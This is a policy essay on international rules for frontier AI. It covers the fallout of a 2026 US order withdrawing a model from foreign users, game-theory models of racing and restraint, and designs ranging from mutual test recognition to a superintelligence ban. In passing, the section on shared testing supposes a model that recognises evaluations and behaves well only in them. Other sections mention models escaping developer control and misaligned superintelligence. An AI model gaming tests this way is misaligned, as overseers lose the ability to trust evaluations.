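The order took effect days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. Macron pressed the United States to share its best models and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they suddenly cut off access. France would also invest more in its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

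*‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies as saying that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Renda feared that the United States had begun to use AI as a weapon against its allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing access set back allies' cyber capabilities, so the order may have weakened the defences of countries that the United States wants to protect.

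The allies had no say in the decision and could not reverse it. A single letter to one company ended access in every country within five hours. That speed would be valuable if criminals had a universal jailbreak, since every hour of use could do more damage. But a government can use the same power when the evidence is weak, and foreign customers lose the model in both cases.

One order supports only limited conclusions. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, was using an untested legal power, and had no settled procedure for reviewing models. It might act differently towards another developer, or once a procedure existed. Nobody knows whether the order prevented an attack, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with Fable 5 in those 18 days. The fact that the government later lifted the controls does not prove they were unnecessary, because Anthropic had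 changed the safeguards by then.

Foreign institutions have to plan for another shutdown even if it is unlikely. Froman says they can build either on American models that they could lose at any time or on domestic and open models, largely Chinese, that are less capable and carry their own risks. A hospital or bank could use an American model and keep an open one as a backup, but it would have to pay to maintain and test both.

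## The argument for shared international rules

When Washington cut off Fable 5's foreign users in June 2026, no agreement between countries laid down what evidence a government needs before it withdraws a model. Several AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and a number of governments now want international rules for frontier AI. These could range from a common set of safety tests to a treaty that limits how fast companies develop new models. The argument for them has five premises:

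1. Harm from frontier models crosses borders.
2. A country with lax rules can undo the caution of others.
3. Countries without developers cannot test frontier models themselves.
4. Competition punishes whoever is careful alone.
5. Sharing test results would make wide access quicker and steadier.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. If the only problem were that most countries cannot test models, publishing test results would solve much of it, and nobody would need a treaty.

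### Borders, lax rules and missing testers

Cyberattacks can cross borders, since an attacker can use a model in one country to break into a hospital in another, but it is hard to say how often this happens. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites figures from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Only 322, about 3%, affected more than one EU country. That figure understates how many attacks cross borders, because it excludes, for example, an attack from outside the EU on a single German company.

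Many harms from AI stay within one country. If a recruitment tool discriminates against older applicants, the country where it happens can deal with it under its own law. The premise that AI harms cross borders therefore supports shared rules for a fairly short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

The damage lax rules do depends on who builds models under them. Suppose one country makes developers test a model thoroughly before they publish its weights, and a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model without testing it. Criminals in the strict country can download the untested model, so the country's caution has delayed its own releases and given it little protection. That caution is worth more if the country's models are well ahead, because defenders can then use the better models first.

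A country with no frontier developers could have no AI law without weakening precautions taken elsewhere, unless developers moved there. This makes an agreement on how companies build models easier to reach than a treaty that needs nearly 200 signatures. A blog post by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

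Most countries cannot test frontier models themselves, and many also lack ways to learn from accidents elsewhere. In its 2026 review of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country can use someone else's test results without shared rules, since anyone can read the reports that Britain's AISI publishes. But it has no assurance that AISI will get access to the next model, or that AISI will look for the dangers that matter most outside Britain.

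### Competition as a game between two states

Whether competition puts cautious states at a disadvantage depends on what each side stands to gain, as a simple game can illustrate. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to make their developers test models thoroughly before release. Testing takes time, so a state that tests alone falls behind, and it is still exposed to the other's untested models. Higher numbers in the table are better for the state that gets them.

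| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A skips the tests** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by testing if B tests (4 rather than 3) and by skipping if B skips (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both test and one where both skip, because in either case neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Both states prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second if each expects the other to skip. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

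Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B testing. A can expect 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from testing and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from skipping, so testing is better when *q* is more than 1/2. If A puts the chance at 40%, it expects 2.2 from testing and 2.4 from skipping, so it skips. Suppose inspectors whom A trusts then report that B's developers are running the tests, and A raises its estimate to 80%. Testing is now worth 3.4 and skipping 2.8, so the report leads A to test even though its interests haven't changed. B needs the same assurance about A, or it will skip and A's new confidence will be mistaken.

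### When information is not enough

The payoff for skipping alone could be 5 instead of 3, for example if the state that skips can take over a market or gain a military advantage. Then if B tests, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by testing. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. A therefore gains 1 by skipping, whatever it believes B will do. Both states skip and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and perfect information about the other side would not solve it.

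An agreement then has to change the payoffs. Suppose that inspectors catch a state that skips with probability *d*, and that being caught costs it *F*. Skipping stops paying when

*d* × *F* > 1.

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2 for the violator. It could be something such as a fine or the loss of access to chips. Somebody also has to be willing to impose it, which is doubtful if both states are cheating.

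Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because this formula leaves out safety, slowing down for the sake of safety always looks like a loss. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman instead argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather hold back as long as the other does.

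Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, show that the case for racing depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4 and mutual restraint gives each side 3. They then cut the lone racer's payoff to 3, because a rival could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres before the winner gained lasting dominance. Racing is then no longer the better choice in every case. They warn against putting much weight on the particular numbers, and the same caution applies to the tables here.

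The answer may also differ from one rule to another. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems about right, because a leading developer would lose only part of its lead by testing for a month but could lose all of it in a long pause. Every major American developer already volunteers for government tests without waiting for Chinese rivals to do the same, so testing when rivals don't may be less of a disadvantage than assumed in the first table. But there are limits, as President Trump's retreat from a 90-day review showed.

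Information can also change the payoffs if it arrives early enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification leaves a state less to gain from cheating because it makes a large lead harder to build. If B learns within a week that A has broken the agreement, B can respond before A gets far ahead, and A's payoff might fall from 5 back towards 3.

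*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that response time shrinks during a long pause. Two countries stop developing more capable models, and each pays to monitor the other. Both keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. The agreement can last only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, this is just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost means the agreement never works.

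These figures come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause agreed between the United States and China. A pause that long would probably need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on new chips.

### Ten regulators or one shared test

Part of the argument for shared international rules is that separate national approvals would make it harder to give every country access to a safe model. Suppose a developer submits a safe model to ten national regulators, each of which wrongly blocks a safe model 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten approve it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one country is shut out. If the ten relied on one shared test with the same error rate, that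 chance would be 5%.

However, a mistake in the shared test shuts out all ten countries at once. The expected number of countries wrongly shut out is 0.5 either way, because ten separate tests would each have a 5% chance of wrongly excluding one country, and the shared test has a 5% chance of wrongly excluding all ten. Sharing a test therefore makes wrongful exclusion less frequent, but it reduces that number only if the shared test is also more accurate.

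A joint review by ten countries might well be more accurate than separate national reviews, because the countries could pool money and scarce specialists. It would also be quicker than ten reviews done one after another. And a developer may not bother with a separate review for a small market, so people there could go without the model even though no regulator decided to block it.

The result is different for an unsafe model. Suppose each test catches 80% of unsafe models, as the better test did in the earlier example. With ten independent regulators, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. With one shared test, it is 20%. If the model could help someone attack any country from anywhere, a single wrong approval may be enough to cause harm, so the shared test is much safer. If the harm stays in the country that approved the model, the average number of countries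 affected is again the same under both systems, at two out of ten.

The drawback of a shared test is that nobody is left to notice when it fails. With separate tests, one regulator's refusal could prompt the others to look again. Ten regulators would almost never all miss the same danger if their mistakes were independent, but regulators who read the same research and use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes. Separate testing would therefore offer less protection than full independence would, and it would also shut countries out less than 40% of the time.

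Countries could share results without relying on a single test. If three teams tested each model with different methods and the majority decided, the chance of blocking a safe model would fall from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of passing an unsafe one would fall from 20% to about 10%, provided the teams' mistakes were independent. The improvement would be smaller if a model could recognise all three tests and behave well in each.

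None of this makes access steadier by itself. Foreign users lost Fable 5 even though two governments had tested it. To prevent that, producer states would have to accept limits on when they can withdraw a model from other countries, a much bigger concession than sharing test results.

### Who makes the argument now

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that society may need to buy time if AI begins to automate AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, says in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,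 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they want the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

The appeal had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to a count quoted by thezvi, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab had signed by the first evening. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed or not heard of the appeal in time.

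The signatories gave very different reasons in their comments, which akrolsmir copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow the race itself. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google worries that developers can test whether a model behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the best ones into private use, so that governments "slow access without slowing the frontier". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

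Two others, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jeff Klingner of Google, saw value in the list of names. Both wrote about common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that everyone else sees the need to coordinate. The two states lack this knowledge in the first version of the game.

The companies endorse shared rules with different emphases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, says the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that this was not "a genuine call to slow down". His suspicion is reasonable because nobody can yet verify a pause, so the promise requires nothing of Anthropic today. But a sincere company that expected to lose by stopping alone would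 also make a conditional promise.

OpenAI puts more weight on access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The World Internet Conference's Chinese-led 2025 report also calls for fair access, but with the United Nations at the centre and equal opportunity for all countries to develop and use AI. It treats access more as a right than as a reward for following rules, and it criticises states that use export controls for strategic advantage. Both sides could support safe AI for everyone and still disagree about whether a country that rejects the rules should get the models.

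In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pace among themselves rather than wait for governments. Competition law may be an obstacle to such an agreement, as Stephanie Chan of Google noted when signing the July appeal.

### Is national regulation enough?

One advantage of national and state laws is that they already exist in the EU and several American states. By contrast, Anthropic notes that the inspection systems behind arms-control treaties took decades to build. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI describes a gradual route in which states settle on similar safeguards, Congress turns them into a national standard, and that standard becomes the basis for a global framework.

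This is a good argument for not waiting, but a weaker one for stopping at national laws. By September, Lehane was "increasingly convinced" that compatible international standards would be necessary, because models and expertise move across borders (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). National laws also do least for countries with no frontier developers. Even with an excellent law, such a country may be unable to make a foreign company hand over a model for testing, especially if its market is small.

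Differences between national laws can also reveal mistakes. California's law, for example, covers risks from internal use that the EU's research exemption may leave out. If every country had copied the European text, the same gap might now exist everywhere, with no working alternative for comparison. An early treaty could keep such a mistake in force for years, since changing the treaty would need the consent of every party.

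Defenders of international rules can answer that a treaty could set a minimum and let countries go further. Countries also learn little from each other's experiments unless they measure results in the same way, which requires some coordination. Trial and error is also a poor safeguard when one bad release could cause a catastrophe abroad. Variety is most useful in rules about procedure, such as how long a review lasts, and least useful in deciding whether anyone may publish a model that could help build a biological weapon.

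Another argument is that the EU already sets standards abroad, which people often call the Brussels effect. Its market is too large for most developers to give up, and building one model that meets European rules may be cheaper than building two. Even without a treaty, customers in Brazil may then get a model that its developer has assessed for European regulators.

EU rules work best beyond Europe when a safety measure is part of the model or the developer's testing, and less well when it is a safeguard that a company can switch on in one country and off in another. A developer can also launch late in Europe, or keep its most dangerous model for internal use elsewhere. The Commission cannot stop sales in Asia, and it could do nothing about the American order in June. Countries outside the EU also have no vote on the rules they would be importing.

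The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not comply. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that a developer who continues while others pause could take the lead. Governments may also have strong reasons to cheat or refuse to sign. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so the US government would risk large losses at home by agreeing to a slowdown.

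States can make an agreement without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each assumed that the other would cheat if it could. If each side may stop complying as soon as it finds a violation, a careful state risks losing only what its rival gains before then. Under an agreement on AI testing, it might lose a month or two of its lead. It could lose its whole lead if a rival violated a pause in AI development, so both sides would need far better inspection before they could safely agree to one.

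## Designs for an international regime

An agreement between countries has to settle who joins, what members must do, who checks them, what happens when a member fails to comply, and what access to AI a member gains. Designs range in strictness from having governments accept each other's test results to banning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything.

### Accepting each other's tests

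Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results or approvals as its own. It needs no new organisation. Each member's institute would test the models built in its own country and pass the results to the other members, which would agree not to repeat the tests. A developer would then face one review instead of a separate one in each member country.

Aviation already works partly this way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese law that accepts a foreign aircraft's airworthiness certificate or a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

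Countries have an extra reason to share the results of AI tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that an AI safety institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, because that access requires a security clearance. Other countries would have to rely on that institute's results or do without them.

But no agreed minimum exists for frontier models, and AISI has said that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. For now, countries could recognise a test result, such as "the model did not complete this simulated attack", but they could hardly recognise a judgement that the model is safe. Each government would still have to decide for itself whether the result was good enough.

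A careless member could also let an unsafe model into every other member's market. In the earlier example of ten separate regulators, an unsafe model had about an 89% chance of getting past at least one, but each approval opened only one market. Here a single approval would open all ten, so a developer could try one institute after another until one approved the model. Assigning each model to one institute would prevent that, but developers might then move to the country with the weakest institute, so members would also have to check each other's work. Trager and colleagues cite the International Electrotechnical Commission as a precedent. Its testing bodies review one another, and its rules bar countries from duplicating tests.

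Members would also need a way to stop relying on a result. After an airliner from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport. Britain made this decision itself, since ICAO can investigate and propose improvements but does not enforce them. A similar right to act alone would let a country react within hours to a dangerous jailbreak.

Like other ways of sharing test results, mutual recognition would not stop the supplying country from withdrawing a model.

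### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a stronger design, which also borrows from aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and American regulators can bar a state's airlines from the United States if they find its oversight inadequate. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would audit how well each country regulates AI, and members would restrict trade with countries it had not certified.

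The IAIO would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. Its staff would therefore not need to see a leading developer's weights or training methods, which might make the United States and China more willing to join. The drawback is that a certificate would show foreign customers that a country has a competent regulator, but would be only indirect evidence of whether a particular model is safe.

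Veland, an imaginary country, has one AI company, two large data centres and no institute that can test a model. It applies to join the regime because the company wants to sell abroad and the data centres need new chips.

To qualify, Veland passes a licensing law. A company needs a licence for each model it trains with more than a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The company also needs a general licence for large-scale training, and must show that its security is good to get one. A data centre needs a licence if it has more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and it may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

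Veland has no testers of its own, so it asks the IAIO to monitor the company directly. IAIO staff do the technical work, while Veland keeps the power to punish the company. Auditors then check that the law is adequate and that officials can enforce it. Once Veland has its certificate, it can buy chips from member countries and sell AI products to them.

Two years later, one of the data centres rents chips to an unlicensed developer, and Veland's regulator does nothing. The IAIO discovers this at its next audit. It would probably offer help first. When an ICAO audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff. But Veland's government does not want to offend the data centre's owner, so it still does nothing, and the IAIO withdraws the certificate. The other members' laws then block exports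 of chips to Veland and imports of its AI products, without a vote on sanctions.

The members could also restrict exports of models, so Veland's hospitals might lose a hosted model because a regulator failed to discipline a data centre. The threat of losing access makes the certificate effective, but the loss would mostly hurt people who had no part in the failure. Members could reduce this harm by cutting off chips first and leaving existing hosted services in place. A hospital's use of a hosted model does little to help an unlicensed developer train a new one.

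The import ban would be the hardest part to apply. Trager and colleagues propose that it cover goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. A customs officer inspecting a pump cannot tell where the model that helped design it was trained, and people can download open weights without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban on trade in chips and hosted services would be easier to enforce.

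### Why the largest markets have to join first

Whether Veland applies depends on the share *m* of the world market that is already closed to uncertified countries. Suppose Veland's AI trade is worth 50 a year, spread evenly across the world market, and following the rules costs it 10. If it stays out, it keeps 50(1 − *m*). If it joins and can still trade with everyone, it gets 50 − 10 = 40. Joining is better once *m* is above 20%.

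Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a country has to cut off uncertified countries to earn its own certificate. This keeps members from leaving the punishing to others, a common problem with sanctions. But Veland would lose its trade with outsiders when it joined. Membership would be worth 50*m* − 10, and joining would be better only if *m* were above 60%.

The stricter version can also collapse more easily. Suppose *m* is 70% and falls to 45% when a large member leaves. Veland now gets 12.5 inside the scheme and 27.5 outside, so it leaves too, as do other countries in its position. Under the looser version, it would still get 40 inside, so it would stay. Trager and colleagues warn of such a cascade, and accept that the stricter version would take more political will to launch. These numbers are invented, but either version needs some of the largest markets from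 the start.

The members are also unlikely to withdraw the American certificate, whatever the audit found, because doing so would cut them off from many of the best models and chips. The threat works well against a country like Veland, but poorly against the countries where most of the danger arises.

The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, is an encouraging precedent for compliance. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but add that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. An AI regime could have the same problem, since a country might pass every audit while its regulator relied on tests that missed a dangerous flaw.

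### Institutions that would supply AI

A certificate gives a poor country the right to buy a model, but the country may not be able to afford it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions, including one that would supply AI.

The other three institutions would mainly improve confidence in developers' safety claims. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on risks and benefits, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It would have less research to draw on, since one recent climate assessment used 14,000 papers and research on the risks of advanced AI was still thin in 2023. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would resemble the IAIO, setting standards, helping countries apply them and perhaps monitoring compliance. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the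 computing power and model access they need for safety work. Ho and colleagues worry that developers might not grant that access, and that the project might draw researchers away from the companies building the models.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and distributes it. One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative could negotiate a lower price for hosted access or pay a developer to improve a model in a neglected language. Ho and colleagues do not expect access alone to achieve much where people lack infrastructure and training, and they are unsure whether the Collaborative would be an effective way to promote development.

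They also suggest, more tentatively, that access could be a reward. A government might agree to stricter regulation, or to limits on military AI, in return for membership. This would work only if the Collaborative offered something countries could not get elsewhere. General access is a weak reward when anyone in a served country can subscribe to Fable 5, and anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Governments would probably concede more for a restricted model such as Mythos 5, or for a promise that nobody would cut off their supply.

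Both are difficult to offer. Restricted models are the most dangerous ones to spread, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a system capable of protecting countries against dangerous AI may itself be exceptionally open to misuse. For secure supply, they cite the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. Stored fuel remains usable after a supplier stops selling it, but hosted access to a model ends when the supplier withdraws it. An AI bank would therefore need its own chips and its own copy of the weights, which thieves could target, in a country whose government had promised not to interfere. It would also need new versions every few months, or its reserve would soon be no better than the open models.

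### Building a shared model

Countries could also reduce their dependence on American and Chinese suppliers by building a model together. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and several European research institutions proposed this in November 2025 in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. The Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) summarises the proposal as a call for "mid-sized economies" to pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent. According to the summary, countries that cannot build advanced models or obtain the hardware will otherwise have to choose between dependence and weakness.

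Members would have access as owners, which is more secure than access as customers. They would still have to agree on who holds the weights and whether one member could cut off another.

Cost is the main obstacle to countries building a frontier model together. Ten countries that pool equal budgets have ten times the money each had alone, but at recent rates the cost of staying at the frontier grows tenfold in about two to three years. A group that could just afford a frontier model at the start would fall behind unless its members kept raising their contributions. It might do better to aim for a model that is a year behind the frontier and good enough for most public services, though such a model would not replace Mythos 5 for a country's cyberdefenders.

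Shared ownership does not make a model safer either. The members would be both developers and regulators, with their own money and prestige at stake, so they would need independent evaluators as much as Anthropic does. They could at least write the evaluators' access into the founding agreement, before a launch deadline gave anyone a reason to limit it.

### The nuclear bargain

Many proposals borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. An AI version might have most countries agree not to train frontier models, or to train them only under inspection, in exchange for guaranteed access to other countries' models. A country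 with no frontier developer would give up little at first, although critics say such bargains entrench the powerful.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on what inspectors would count, because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. Chips are a better equivalent, and Trager and colleagues think computing power may be the easiest ingredient of AI to control internationally. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Counting chips could help inspectors find a secret training project. It would be much less useful for finding someone who runs a stolen model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

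The amount that matters also changes faster for AI. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that means ten times fewer operations, a developer that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in two years and 10²⁴ in four. A treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limit to restrict the same level of performance, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

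Non-Proliferation Treaty inspections verify the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, but AI inspectors would have to visit the United States and China, where the most advanced AI work takes place, mostly inside private companies. Inspectors might learn from those companies how to train a better model, and Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. Under the IAEA's procedure, violations would go to the UN Security Council, where either country could veto action against itself.

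Some critics reject arms control for AI altogether, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. According to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank where Dodge works, AI is a general-purpose capability, and it is a "category error" to treat it as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. China, according to the same analysis, is behind in several areas and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

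AI models are general-purpose, which is a strong argument against any treaty that tries to separate military models from civilian ones. It is a weaker argument against requiring a licence for every training run above a threshold, because inspectors would not have to decide what the model was for. Such a licence would still restrict economically valuable work, so a state would give up more by agreeing to it than by limiting its missiles.

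An agreement on AI might be easier to reach than one on nuclear weapons in one respect. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A state that believed this would have a reason to hold back even if nobody was watching, unless it expected to keep control of its own system.

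### A treaty that could halt training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which training continues unless the evidence shows that a model is too dangerous. The treaty would cover military and civilian models, and they think it would be ineffective without the United States and China.

AI safety institutes such as AISI would set a threshold for training computation and revise it as algorithms improved. They or other public bodies would test every model above the threshold at intervals during its development and at the end, with access to some or all of its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. If the institutes decided a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state where it was being developed would have to make the developer pause.

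This would give outsiders much more information than most pre-release checks do now, and it would cover models that a company uses only internally. But it would depend heavily on other countries trusting the home state. They would have to trust the results from its institute, so the treaty would need mutual recognition, and trust its government to enforce a pause on a company that might be worth more than most members' economies.

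Scholefield and colleagues leave the standard of proof unclear. They want the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Evaluators often cannot reach either conclusion. In its October review of Anthropic, for example, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it could not rule out misalignment. The treaty might have stopped Anthropic's work if doubt is enough for a pause, but it would not have if the institutes must establish the danger. Negotiators would need to settle this before signing, because it determines whether developers can continue when the evidence is weak.

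The threshold is just as contentious. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models. One draft, by Tolga Bilge, also prohibits all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. California's law treats models as frontier starting at four times that figure, so Bilge's draft would prohibit every model the law covers. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold and would not exempt an international laboratory.

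The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would do less for access. During a pause, people could keep using existing models, but nobody would get the new model. Even after a model was approved, its developer could refuse to serve a member country. Scholefield and colleagues suggest trade and a share of AI's benefits as incentives for countries to sign, but a right to use approved models would have to be a separate promise.

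Negotiators could also begin with the two leading states. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the online journal Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If the race is a stag hunt, as described earlier, the case for mutual restraint depends on this verification, because each state will hold back only if it can see that the other is doing so.

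### Banning superintelligence

The strictest proposals would prohibit superintelligence without waiting for tests of a particular model. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* starts from the claim that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, whoever builds it.

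Under the treaty described in the FAR.AI talk, members would ban large training runs, limit some kinds of research, and set up an international body to monitor compliance and penalise violators. Without the limits on research, a cap on computation would not stay effective for long. Suppose the cap is a hundredth of the computation needed to train a superintelligence today. If the amount needed falls tenfold every two years, a developer could build one within the cap after four years. Negotiators could keep lowering the cap, which would restrict more and more harmless work, or try to slow the research that makes training more efficient. Such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because it may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

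The release rule given at the beginning shows why supporters of a ban do not want to rely on tests. If the harm from a failure would be a million times the benefit, a developer should release a model only if its safety claim has less than about a one-in-a-million chance of being false. No existing test can support a claim that strong. Someone who accepts this can still oppose a ban, for example because they think the harm is exaggerated or expect a secret project to escape detection.

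The drafts are more provisional than their precise numbers suggest. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, calls many of its thresholds guesses that need further study. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. It also says that governments may prefer smaller steps at first, which would keep open the option of a later shutdown.

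A ban could let people keep the models they already use, but it would limit how much better those models could become. The loss would be greatest for people waiting for a medical advance that a more capable model might have produced. Rich and poor countries would both lose access to later models, although rich countries could more easily manage without them.

### Starting small or waiting for a crisis

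None of the stronger designs looks easy to agree on in normal times. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. In 1944, 52 governments took only about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO, but they had a common interest in safe air travel. Trager and colleagues think the leading states' interests diverge more on AI. An agreement that governments write in a panic could also lock a bad threshold into law.

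Governments could instead sign a framework convention, as they did for climate change. It would set general aims and leave detailed obligations to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report a concern that such a convention could be too broad, and a suggestion to address this by listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. The first protocol could cover mutual recognition, since safety institutes could begin sharing results before governments agreed on a limit to training. This would also give governments some experience of relying on each other's evidence before a pause depended on it.

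| Design | Effect on access | Effect on confidence in safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | One review can open every member's market, but the supplying country can still withdraw the model | Countries without testers can use good foreign results, but a careless tester can mislead every member |
| Certification of countries | Members can trade in chips and AI products, and lose that trade if they lose their certificate | It establishes that a country has a working regulator, but gives only indirect evidence about any one model |
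| Scientific commission or joint safety project | No direct effect | Governments get better shared evidence, if developers give researchers enough access |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Poorer countries get cheaper access and help with using it, but secure supply requires a separate copy of the weights | Little direct effect, although its experts could study new threats early |
| Jointly built model | Members own a model that no outside supplier can switch off, but it may trail the frontier | Members can guarantee evaluators full access to their own model, but not to anyone else's |
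| Nuclear-style bargain | Countries that accept limits get a promise of supply, which producer states would have to keep | Inspectors can look for secret training, but must work inside the leading states to check the most capable models |
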